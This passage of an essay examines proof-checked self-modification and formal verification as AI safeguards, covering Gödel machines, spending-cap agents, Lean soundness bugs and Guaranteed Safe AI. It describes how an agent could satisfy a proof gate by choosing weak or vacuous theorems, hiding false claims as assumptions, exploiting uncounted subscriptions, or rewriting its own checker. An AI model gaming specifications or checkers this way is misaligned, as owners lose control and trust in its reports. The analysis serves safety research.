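None of these is trivial. A Gödel machine needs a description of its processor, like Appel and colleagues', as well as axioms about its rewards, its environment and its own software. In LCF, a separate type checker protects the theorems, but a Gödel machine's corresponding protection is part of the software it is meant to improve. The searcher also stops at the first target theorem, even if a coding error produced it.

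### Memory readings as theorems

The instruction `state2theorem` adds theorems without deriving them. In Schmidhuber's example, a call at step 7,770,000 that reads bits 6 to 9 might add the theorem that these bits were 1001 at step 7,775,555. The machine needs the extra 5,555 steps to check that the bits are readable and to read the clock.

The machine needs an instruction like this because it can't deduce its inputs from its initial state. Running a program is also sometimes the quickest way to find out its output. Schmidhuber justifies the instruction on the grounds that the computation so far has shown the theorem to be true. He recognises that some readings are unreliable, such as those of the instruction pointer, which changes many times while the machine is reading it. A fixed routine in the initial software therefore tests whether the chosen bits might change during the reading, and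 if so the instruction does nothing.

That routine and the time label both have to be correct. A less obvious danger is that each reading works like a new axiom, which can conflict with the old ones. Suppose the hardware and initial-state axioms imply that bit 6 is 0 at a certain time, but a fault in the memory chip has flipped it to 1. `state2theorem` correctly adds the theorem that bit 6 is 1. A technique can now prove that bit 6 is both 0 and 1, and therefore prove anything else, including a target theorem for a switchprog that wipes the memory.

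In this case, the axioms were consistent when the designer wrote them, but they wrongly describe the hardware as never failing, and the machine's own observations then contradict them. The axioms must therefore stay consistent, both with one another and with everything the machine later reads.

### What Theorem 4.1 assumes

Schmidhuber's main result, Theorem 4.1, assumes that the utility function can be written in the formal system and that the system is consistent. It states that any rewrite the machine makes after proving a target theorem is then "globally optimal". Here this means only that starting switchprog now has a higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative. A rewrite can therefore be globally optimal even if a far better program exists, as long as the searcher would never have found a proof for that program.

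In the proof, the machine at time $t_1$ can either run switchprog or keep searching. The right-hand side of the target theorem is the utility of continuing to search, which already accounts for every rewrite the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber argues that if one of those rewrites made waiting the better choice, the searcher could not have proved the target theorem, assuming the system is consistent.

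The last step is to infer that the target theorem is true from the fact that it has a proof. Consistency alone does not justify this inference, since it guarantees only that the negation has no proof. One also needs to know that the system would have proved the negation if the theorem had been false.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) take the same step when they reconstruct the design in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They prove that a certain kind of self-inspecting program makes the same sequence of rewrites as a Gödel machine. They then apply Theorem 4.1 to that program, arguing that consistency makes a proved utility comparison true. Whether consistency is enough depends on what kind of statement the comparison is.

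### When consistency is enough

A consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic proves no false statement of the form "this never happens" about a fully specified computation, meaning one whose program and starting data are known and which receives no outside input. Suppose a system that includes basic arithmetic proves that such a computation never prints an error message, but the computation prints one at step 5,000. The system can also prove that the message appears by working through those 5,000 steps, so it is inconsistent.

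The argument relies on the fact that even simple axioms can settle any question that a finite calculation can answer. LibreTexts' *An Old Friend* illustrates this with the formula "x is twice some number no larger than x". We can check whether it holds for a given x by trying the numbers up to x, and a short list of arithmetic axioms is enough to prove that it holds for 2.

The spending-cap theorem is a "never" statement, since it rules out any list of requests that takes the total over 100. If it were false, some finite list would break the cap, and the system could prove this by adding up the approved amounts. The owner therefore only needs the system to be consistent to be sure that the theorem is true of the routine as specified.

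A consistent system can still prove false statements of the form "this eventually happens". If a program searches forever without finding its target, no finite calculation shows this, so a system may be unable to refute the claim that the program will succeed. For example, a program could go through all proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, looking for a contradiction. If PA is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, the program never finds one. PA also cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the axiom "PA contains a contradiction" leaves the system consistent. The new system then proves that the program will eventually find a contradiction. Van Oosten (2013) points out in *Is PA + ~Con(PA) a complete theory?* that some of the "eventually" statements this system proves are false.

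A claim that one program is better than another can easily contain an "eventually" statement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple score, which is 1 if a program eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the old program stops at once and outputs 0, while the new program searches PA for a contradiction and outputs 1 if it succeeds. The extended system proves that the new program scores higher, although both score 0.

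Under a Gödel machine's utility function, the same kind of mistake can reduce the machine's reward. Let B be a set of true axioms, and let A be B together with the axiom "B contains a contradiction". By the same argument as for PA, A is consistent. The machine has no fixed lifetime and must choose between two options by time $t_1$. It can press a lever that gives a total reward of 1, or it can give up the lever for good and search B for a contradiction, with a reward of 2 if it finds one. A proves that the search will earn 2, so it proves the target theorem for switching to the search. The machine switches and earns nothing, however long it runs. The rewrite is a mistake even though both premises of Theorem 4.1 hold.

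No designer would add this axiom on purpose, but a designer could easily make the same kind of mistake by assuming that a computation always finishes when it doesn't. Assuming that every target theorem the system proves is true repairs the theorem. The last step of the proof then needs no further argument, but the designer has to justify a much stronger assumption.

A fixed lifetime helps because it turns "eventually" into "within T steps", which a finite calculation can settle. To make expected reward computable, Moser and colleagues also require finitely many actions and observations, probabilities and rewards that are computable rational numbers, and a limit on the machine's computing time at each step. A finite calculation can then find the number on each side of the target theorem. If the comparison were false, a system with a full description of the environment could prove it false,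 so consistency is enough to stop the system from also proving it true.

| Statement | Is consistency enough to make a proved statement true? |
|---|---|
| The specified routine never lets the total exceed 100 | Yes |
| The specified program eventually finds a solution | No |
| Switching has higher utility, under Moser and colleagues' conditions | Yes, in the environment that the axioms describe |
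| Switching has higher utility, with no limit on lifetime | Not in general |
| The real lever pays a reward for each press | No |

### Consistent but false axioms about the environment

The last row of the table concerns the most ordinary kind of error. Schmidhuber describes an environment where the best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly, and notes that a short proof could show that the machine should stop what it is doing and start pressing. He adds that when repeating one action forever earns the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, to save time.

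Suppose that the axioms describe a lever that always gives a reward, but the real lever stops giving rewards after a week. The axioms don't contradict one another. The machine proves a target theorem, deletes its proof searcher and starts pressing the lever. It keeps pressing after the rewards stop, and it can no longer search for a proof that it should do something else. Every step of the original proof was valid, and the utility comparison was correct for the environment the axioms describe.

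A designer can reduce this risk by making weaker assumptions. For example, the environment axioms might allow any computable probability distribution instead of describing one lever exactly, which makes them more likely to cover the real environment. However, a theorem that has to hold for every distribution in a larger set is harder to prove, so the machine may make fewer changes.

### One rewritable memory

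Proof-carrying code works only if the code's author cannot alter the checker. Moser and colleagues call the Gödel machine the canonical example of "proof-carrying updates", a design in which a gate accepts a new program only if it comes with a proof of improvement. They call such a gate sound by construction, but they specify that a fixed, sound proof system checks the proof. A Gödel machine's proof system is not fixed, and Schmidhuber assumes only that it is consistent.

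At first, the Gödel machine has some separation between author and recipient. A diagram in Schmidhuber's 2009 paper distinguishes the parts of memory that proof techniques may write to from those that only switchprog can change. Proof techniques can read the initial software, with its axioms and instructions, but not write to it. However, software on the same machine maintains this separation.

The barrier lasts only until the first switch, because switchprog can replace the axioms, the rules, `check()` and the utility function. Schmidhuber expects the machine to do some of this, for example by adding useful theorems to its axioms so that it doesn't have to prove them again. If the old checker wrongly accepted a rewrite, the new checker could be worse than the old one, and nothing outside the machine would still apply the original rules. With proof-carrying code, accepting one bad filter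 may also do serious damage, but if the policy protects the checker's memory, accepting a good filter never changes the checker.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a safety rule stored in a self-modifying program's own code can only be "soft", because the program can also change the code that enforces the rule. A rule that must always hold needs outside protection, such as hardware that the program can't write to. They note that a Gödel machine also stores the text of its axioms in rewritable memory. Their supporting theorem shows that some sequence of rewrites leads to any given code, but its proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change. A Gödel machine with true axioms and correct instructions might never follow most of those sequences. The theorem therefore shows that the safety rule depends on the checker being right every time, not that the machine will remove the rule.

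### Hutter's fixed proof checker

Marcus Hutter's AIXI(t,l), the system that Schmidhuber considers closest to his own, uses proofs but does not rewrite its proof checker. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes how the system chooses among programs that each output an action and an estimate of the future reward they will earn. A program could be chosen because its estimate is too high, so the system uses only programs with a proof that they never overestimate their reward.

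It finds them in a set-up phase. The designer specifies the logic, axioms and inference rules in advance. The system then generates every bit string of a given length, $l_P$, and tests whether it is a proof that some program never overrates itself. It keeps each program of length at most l for which it finds such a proof. In every later cycle, it runs each remaining program for at most t steps and takes the action proposed by the program with the highest claim. The programs write to a separate tape, so they can't change the procedure that selects among them.

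| | Proof-carrying code | Gödel machine | AIXI(t,l) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the proofs | The program's author | Proof techniques inside the machine | A search through all strings of a fixed length |
| Time of checking | Before the program first runs | Throughout the machine's life | Once, during set-up |
| Can an accepted program replace the checker? | No, if the policy protects it | Yes | No |

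The set-up time grows in proportion to $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$. Proofs of only 100 bits are far too short for any interesting theorem, yet testing all of the roughly $10^{30}$ strings of that length would take some 40 trillion years at a billion strings a second. Schmidhuber counts the fixed prover as a weakness, since the system can never speed it up. He also stresses that Theorem 4.1 depends on all of the software being modifiable.

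The fixed prover is an advantage for someone who wants to know what they are trusting, because they have to examine only one checker and one set of axioms, and neither changes. A fixed checker also doesn't require such a slow search. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* suggests finding the proofs with heuristics, genetic algorithms or advanced theorem provers instead of trying every string. A designer could improve these search methods without changing the checker, as in proof-carrying code.

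AIXI(t,l) still depends on the soundness of its logic. One can approximate the true expected reward from below but not compute it exactly. If a program's estimate of its own expected reward is too high, the approximations never reach that estimate, and no finite calculation is guaranteed to reveal the error. A consistent but unsound system could therefore prove that such a program does not overestimate its reward, and the selection procedure would then follow that program's output.

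### Schmidhuber's replies

Schmidhuber ends his paper by answering common questions, including whether formal proof makes sense in an uncertain world. He replies that the designer only has to add the standard axioms of probability, and that machine learning researchers regularly prove theorems about random environments. This answers the worry that proofs can't deal with uncertainty, but it doesn't help if the real environment is outside the possibilities the axioms allow.

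Schmidhuber argues that the machine could not give itself a bogus utility function that promises huge rewards without first proving that the change was useful according to its present utility function. He also argues that later rewrites would not be destructive, because the machine makes the first rewrite only if it has proved it useful, taking into account all the later ones it leads to, so that all "meta-levels" collapse into one. Both replies are reasonable if everything the machine proves is true. But if an axiom is false or a rule is miscoded, the machine could prove that a bogus utility function was an improvement.

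He also answers a question about undecidability by saying that the machine ignores any improvement whose value it can't prove, and that humans are no better off. Moser and colleagues show that, with their simple score, any gate that relies on a fixed proof checker misses infinitely many genuine improvements, because no program can list all the programs that never output 1.

None of the eight questions asks what happens if the axioms are false or the instructions contain a bug. Schmidhuber comes closest in a short passage on probabilistic hardware, where he accepts that all physical hardware is prone to error and that for a realistic machine "there is no such thing as a certain theorem", only statements that are true with some probability. The proof verifier would have to account for this. He adds that probabilities avoid some problems of consistency, since an observation that doesn't match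 a merely probable prediction need not contradict it. A machine that treated its hardware as 99.9999% reliable would not have to derive a contradiction from one flipped bit.

This is a sensible change, but it removes much of what made verification trivial. If the hardware makes an undetected error once in $10^{12}$ proof steps, independently each time, a proof with a billion steps has about a one in a thousand chance of containing an error. The verifier then has to estimate how reliable the whole derivation is, instead of just checking the form of the last line. It needs an error rate that someone must supply, and it has to make the estimate on the same hardware. Schmidhuber does not describe how such a verifier would work.

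Later designs with "Gödel machine" in their names often give up the proof. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace it with a statistical test that limits the risk of accepting bad changes over a whole series of rewrites. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on benchmark scores, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes.

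## Whether the proved statement is the right one

A Gödel machine whose axioms wrongly describe a lever can make a harmful rewrite based on a valid proof. Any system that requires proofs runs the same risk, because the checker compares a proof only with a formal statement, not with what anyone wanted the statement to achieve. The owner therefore needs a specification (a formal statement of what the program must or must never do) that matches the intention, and assumptions that are true where the program will run.

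### Three spending caps that fail

In the spending-cap example, the agent proves that the running total $s_k$ never exceeds 100. Even if the checker, the logic and the hardware are perfect, a small fault in the theorem or its assumptions can cost the owner more than 100.

The fault may be in a definition. Suppose the agent can make purchases and take out subscriptions, but whoever defined "total spent" counted only purchases, because the agent had no subscriptions at the time. The agent then submits a routine that applies the cap to purchases and approves every subscription. The theorem is true of this routine, by the same induction as before. If the agent buys goods for 90 and takes out a subscription for 30, the owner has paid 120.

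A theorem is empty if nothing can satisfy its assumptions. Suppose the agent usually sorts its requests by size, and the theorem begins "for every sequence in which each request is smaller than the one before". The theorem is about infinite sequences of non-negative whole numbers, with finite lists padded with zeros, and no such sequence can keep decreasing forever. If the first request is 50, the 51st is at most 0 and the 52nd would have to be negative. Because no sequence meets the assumption, any claim about the sequences that meet it is true. The agent could therefore submit a routine that approves every request, together with a correct proof that the approved total never exceeds 100.

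Finally, an axiom about the payment service may be false. The proof needs an axiom that links approved amounts to money leaving the account, such as "the service carries out each approved payment exactly once". But the service's confirmation sometimes gets lost, so the agent's software sends the payment again and the service pays twice. One approved request for 60 then takes 120 out of the account.

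A checker can help with the empty assumption if the owner also demands a proof that at least one sequence of requests meets the theorem's assumptions. No such proof exists for the shrinking sequence. This wouldn't catch an assumption that is logically possible but never true in practice. Someone who knows about subscriptions would have to read the definition to notice that they are missing, and someone would have to find out how the service behaves to discover the double payment.

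Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates similar faults with very small Lean files. In one file, "2 + 2 = 5" is a true statement about a number system that contains only one number. Another redefines the plus sign so that it adds one extra. A third proves that 1 is prime, because its definition of "prime" doesn't require a prime to be at least 2. All three files passed the ordinary build, a replay of the stored proofs and a separate checker written in Rust. Only someone who read the statements and definitions would have noticed the faults. A file that declared "2 + 2 = 5" as an axiom also passed the build, but the claim appeared in the list of axioms that Lean prints. An agent could keep a false claim off that list by making it an assumption inside the theorem instead.

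### Errors in verified distributed systems

These faults also occur in serious projects. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three came with machine-checked proofs. The researchers read the code, tested it under network and disk faults, and found 16 bugs:

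| Layer | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and disk) | 11 | Verdi's server assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the theorem prover had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | A test checked a condition that was always true |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

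The always-true condition was in a sample program for Chapar. One user uploads a photo and then a post announcing it. Another user's program reads the post and, if it finds the announcement, is supposed to check that the photo is there too. Instead, it checked that the post was not empty, which it had just established, so the check could never fail.

The other specification bug was in IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and IronFleet's code discarded the duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this check by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that it was consistent with their understanding of linearizability, the property they had set out to prove. Fonseca and colleagues counted it as a bug because applications generally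 expect each request to take effect only once. A proof checker can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what the specification should have required.

Many of the shim-layer bugs resemble the false axiom about the payment service. For example, Chapar's verified algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages, so a repeated old update could overwrite a newer one.

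The study is also good evidence for verification, although it covers only three research prototypes. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on it and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to implement, but every bug they found was outside the verified protocols. In four unverified systems, 12 of 555 bugs reported over one year were in the protocols, though they warn against comparing bug counts directly. They explain that a verified component can go wrong only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier has a matching flaw that hides it.

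They also describe two ways to test a specification. One is negative testing, in which someone deliberately breaks the program and checks whether verification still succeeds. If it does, the specification doesn't require whatever the change removed. Their tool made random changes to IronFleet's code and took between 18 and about 8,000 attempts on average, depending on the function, to rediscover the problem with duplicates. The owner of the spending agent could run the same kind of test by deleting the cap from the routine and asking the agent for a proof. If the theorem assumes an ever-shrinking sequence, the agent will still find a proof.

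The other method is to prove surprising consequences of the specification. The researchers combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single operation could take the counter to any value. They recommend that people who did not write the specification should write such tests.

### Translating statements into Lean

AI systems now write many formal statements as well as proofs, a task known as autoformalisation. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists questions to ask before accepting AI-written Lean code as evidence for a result. He first asks whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, then whether the code compiles, which is not always easy to check. To compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

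Buzzard gives a faulty version of the same theorem, in which $a^n+b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but, if Lean is sound, will not accept a proof of it. This kind of mistake is fairly harmless, because it makes the statement too strong to prove. But leaving subscriptions out of a spending total makes the theorem weaker, and so easier to prove.

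Someone who knows Lean can spot the problem with zero by reading two lines. Other statements depend on far more code. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines on top of Lean's main mathematics library. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

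Treating a proof as evidence that the definitions are right is sensible for a classification. If a supposedly complete list defines a group wrongly, it will probably omit the real one, which would make the theorem false. The same reasoning is dangerous for a safety theorem, because a wrong definition may be the reason a proof exists.

The Lean code may also prove a different theorem from the one readers have in mind. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of the 290 cases with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

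### Why no program can check every translation

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that no program can check translations of mathematical texts in general as reliably as Lean checks proofs.

Their main example is a textbook that picks a polynomial p and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which $p(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$ has no solution in natural numbers. The book sets $r = 1/(N+1)$ and remarks that $(r+1)^2 = r^2+2r+1$. The remark makes sense only if N exists. N does not exist for the polynomial $x_1 + x_2 - n$, because every n has the solution $x_1 = n$, $x_2 = 0$. A faithful translator should not translate the remark in this case. But the Lean function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translator that uses this function gets N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the result.

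To avoid the mistake in every case, a translator would have to determine whether N exists for any given polynomial. Bastounis and colleagues use results about Hilbert's tenth problem, on whether polynomial equations have whole-number solutions, to show that no program can do this when k is 9 or more. This would remain impossible even with a device that could determine whether any given program eventually stops. A program could use the device to test n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, but if every n has a solution, the search would never end. Bastounis and colleagues extend the result to harder problems, with no upper limit on the difficulty.

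This rules out a translator that handles every text correctly, but not a cautious one that refuses whenever it can't establish that N exists. The cautious translator would also refuse some good texts. People or programs may still be able to translate a particular statement correctly. The spending-cap theorem, for instance, doesn't depend on an unsolved polynomial equation.

The argument also doesn't cast doubt on the formal theorem that Lean has checked. Bastounis and colleagues discuss OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. OpenAI published the proof both as a paper and as Lean code, and the two differ in places. For example, to bound a function's first m derivatives, one lemma in the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the Lean version needs m + 5 and so proves a weaker result. The two versions also give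 different bounds on the effect of pressure and prove them by different methods. The Lean code therefore can't confirm those steps in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct.

Differences of this kind matter to mathematicians, who want to learn from the paper, but they matter much less for a proof requirement. In another of the examples, a user gave a chatbot a faulty proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when x is at least −1, and the chatbot returned a correct Lean proof of the same statement. If the agent gave a faulty informal explanation of its spending cap but a correct Lean proof, the owner would have no reason to object, because the owner relies on the theorem and its assumptions, not on the agent's informal explanation.

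AI systems are not yet reliable at checking one another's translations. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. It had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who looked at one of the books. Meta had counted 56% of that book's target statements as formalised, but McCarthy could not find one of those without a fatal error.

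*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a different check, which translates a statement from ordinary language into logic and back. The method looks for the step where the translation went wrong and repairs only that step. Bastounis and colleagues object that the translation back may also be unfaithful. It could still help the owner of the spending agent. If it read "purchases never exceed 100", the owner might well ask about subscriptions.

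### Proofs about the physical world

Even if the translation is faithful, the axioms about the payment service are still untested. Two well-known proposals would rely on axioms about far more complicated things.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want dangerous equipment such as drones, DNA synthesisers and AI chips to act only after secure hardware has checked a proof that the action meets a formal specification. An AI system could write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. People would remain in charge of the specification, with help from AI. Formal rules, such as a voting procedure, would control changes to the specifications.

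Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable AI. They argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI system may find. The argument is correct for a finite computer with a complete description, because every state it can reach can in principle be checked. But when the description is incomplete, a proof may be missing only because the axioms are too weak. Without any axiom about the payment service, nobody can prove that at most 100 leaves the account, even if the service never makes a mistake.

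*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the problem into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. In the spending-cap example, the payment service's behaviour belongs in the world model and the limit of 100 in the specification.

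They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Black-box simulators trained on data rank near the bottom, cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, explains that a simulator with accurate predictions isn't enough, because errors in observation, memory, planning or feedback can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that people can analyse formally and whose errors people can measure.

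### Whether a world model can be good enough

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs are about systems of symbols, while the threats that worry people most involve human bodies, minds and societies. Even with the right laws, a model would need detailed data about its starting conditions. Dickson points out that one of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes of a single, specially simplified cell's life, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

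Dickson also gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its landing software, but this did not guarantee that every transistor would work or that the rover would land safely. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

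Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If the axioms about the payment service fail for at most one payment in a million, the guarantee over 1,000 payments is about 99.9%. If they fail for up to one in a thousand, it is about 37%. Someone has to supply this bound on the failure rate, $\varepsilon$, and a proof can't show that it is right.

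In a comment on Dickson's essay, Martinez Suñe adds that the specification may allow a small probability of harm, so the approach doesn't depend on a zero failure rate.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct for any temperature below that limit. The model needs to allow for everything that can really happen, but it can also allow for things that can't. Specialists call such a model a sound over-approximation.

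In the spending agent example, the owner replaces the axiom that the service pays each request exactly once with the weaker axiom that it pays at most twice. A routine that stops approving requests at a total of 50 then provably keeps the real cost within 100. But if the service usually pays once, the agent can spend only about half its budget. If the axiom allows any number of repeats, the only provably safe routine is one that never approves a payment.

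The disagreement is largely about how often a model can be both broad enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. In a comment on Ammann's post, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, calls the idea that such models are feasible "risible". He complains that advocates discuss simple, closed settings when they defend the approach as practical, and general AI systems when they argue that it is necessary. Another commenter asks how anyone could over-approximate human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving safety for all of them. That seems workable for pedestrians near a self-driving car, because they can move only so fast. It is much less clear that it would work for people talking to a very persuasive AI system, because any realistic set might include people doing whatever the system suggests.

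Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models of the world are possible. But they need a model that people can inspect, and the system's model might be as hard to inspect as the system. Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model those assumptions are at least written down where people can examine them.

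Part of the dispute over DNA comes from confusion about what the advocates proposed. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Hatfield-Dodds, treats the proposal as a demand to prove that a piece of DNA is safe for humans, which would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied, in a comment on Ammann's post, that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. He said that he and Tegmark had not proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe. Their 2023 paper, however, suggests that AI systems for biochemical design should work only on designs that are "provably safe for humans".

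The version with a list is far more practical, because checking a sequence against a list only requires comparing symbols. It still relies on the board to judge which sequences belong on the list. If the board lists a harmful sequence by mistake, the machine can make it without violating the specification.

### What ARIA has funded since

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed Dalrymple's ideas with £59 million for the programme described in its *Safeguarded AI*. The programme originally focused on software that controls physical systems. Six teams studied how to connect specifications with society's values and with governance. ARIA reports that another project built mathematical models of medicine supply chains and is now working with industrial partners.

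In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that it had cancelled the selection process for the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme. It also widened the work on mathematical tools to cover areas such as software and hardware verification. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the programme now aims to produce an open-source toolkit that large groups of AI agents can use to make formally verified products quickly. The first main use is cybersecurity. ARIA says that under a recent call for proposals, some teams are to build and verify security-critical components and another is to attack them.

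ARIA attributes the change to rapid progress in AI. The programme now concentrates on software and hardware, where specifications are easier to write than for medicine or human behaviour. The attacking team is a sensible addition because it may find failures that the specifications don't cover.

### Who writes the specification

If the agent writes its own theorem, the owner is again trusting the agent's judgement. Even an honest agent may choose a weak theorem because it is easy to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn about Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, an agent trying to buy as much as possible under a cap on purchases has a reason to look for spending that the cap may not count, such as subscriptions.

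There are several ways to keep this decision away from the agent:

| Arrangement | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes a specification for each change | The agent can't choose an easy theorem | People make mistakes, and the agent has to wait for them |
| A person writes one specification, which the agent can't alter | One careful review covers every later change | It may not cover new abilities or new services |
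| The agent drafts a specification and an independent reviewer approves it | It can deal with changes that nobody foresaw | The reviewer may miss a subtle weakness |

A specification isn't necessarily right because a person wrote it, since people wrote the faulty specifications that Fonseca and colleagues found. A fixed specification is the best choice for a simple rule like a spending cap, because many people can examine and test it before the agent starts work. It is less suitable for a change to how the agent plans its week.

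Independent review is more flexible, but its value depends on how much the reviewer can read and on whether the reviewer would make the same mistakes as the author. Few owners could review 5,600 lines of definitions, and Meta's textbooks show the risk of leaving the job to other AI systems. AI can still make human review easier. ARIA planned to fund AI assistants that help people write and review world models and specifications, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could produce cases where two proposed specifications give different answers. For the spending cap, one such case is a purchase of 90 followed by a subscription of 30. An owner could decide which answer is right in seconds, without reading any Lean.

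The owner can fix a specification and still let the agent propose a different one, provided that the new one implies the old. Suppose the owner has fixed the theorem that purchases never exceed 100, and the agent proposes to prove that purchases and subscriptions together never exceed 90. The new theorem implies the old one, and the checker can verify this, so the owner loses nothing by accepting it. Necula and Lee had the same condition in mind when they allowed a programmer to propose a new safety policy.

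A stronger conclusion is harder to prove, but an extra axiom makes more statements provable, possibly including false ones. If the agent wants to use a new payment service, it needs new axioms about that service, and a proof that relies on them can't show that they are true. The owner, or someone the owner trusts, has to read the service's terms and test it, for example by cutting the connection halfway through a payment to see whether the service pays twice.

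## Errors found in proof checkers and what a second checker adds

An owner who has the right theorem and true axioms can still install a bad rewrite if an error in the checker's code lets an invalid proof through. Programmers call such an error a soundness bug. They usually demonstrate one by getting the checker to accept a proof of "False", a statement that is never true and implies every other statement.

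For many years, people found very few soundness bugs in Lean. That changed in 2026, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, attributes the change to AI models, which became very good at finding bugs and also began to write more and larger proofs. Joachim Breitner works on Lean at the Lean FRO, which develops it.

### The first searches with AI

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to look for soundness bugs in proof checkers. The search produced seven proofs of False in Rocq and two in nanoda, a separate checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. It produced none in Lean's official kernel.

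That result turned out to be weak evidence that the official kernel was sound. On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel did not check one kind of definition for undefined variables. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect people who used comparator, the tool that compares the theorem a submission proves with the owner's copy.

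### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The next bug was more serious. According to the Collatz conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Nobody has found a counterexample. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing step, and it passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda.

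On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the developers had a fix within an hour.

The proof used two unrelated errors, one in each checker. Lean users can declare new types, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. Such a type is called nested because the trees appear inside another type, the list. To handle a nested type, the official kernel generates an auxiliary type, and it could lose parts of the original declaration in the process and never check them. Nanoda did check those parts, but in one kind of expression it failed to verify the name of a type. The proof put an expression of this kind, which the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted, in a part of the declaration that the official kernel skipped.

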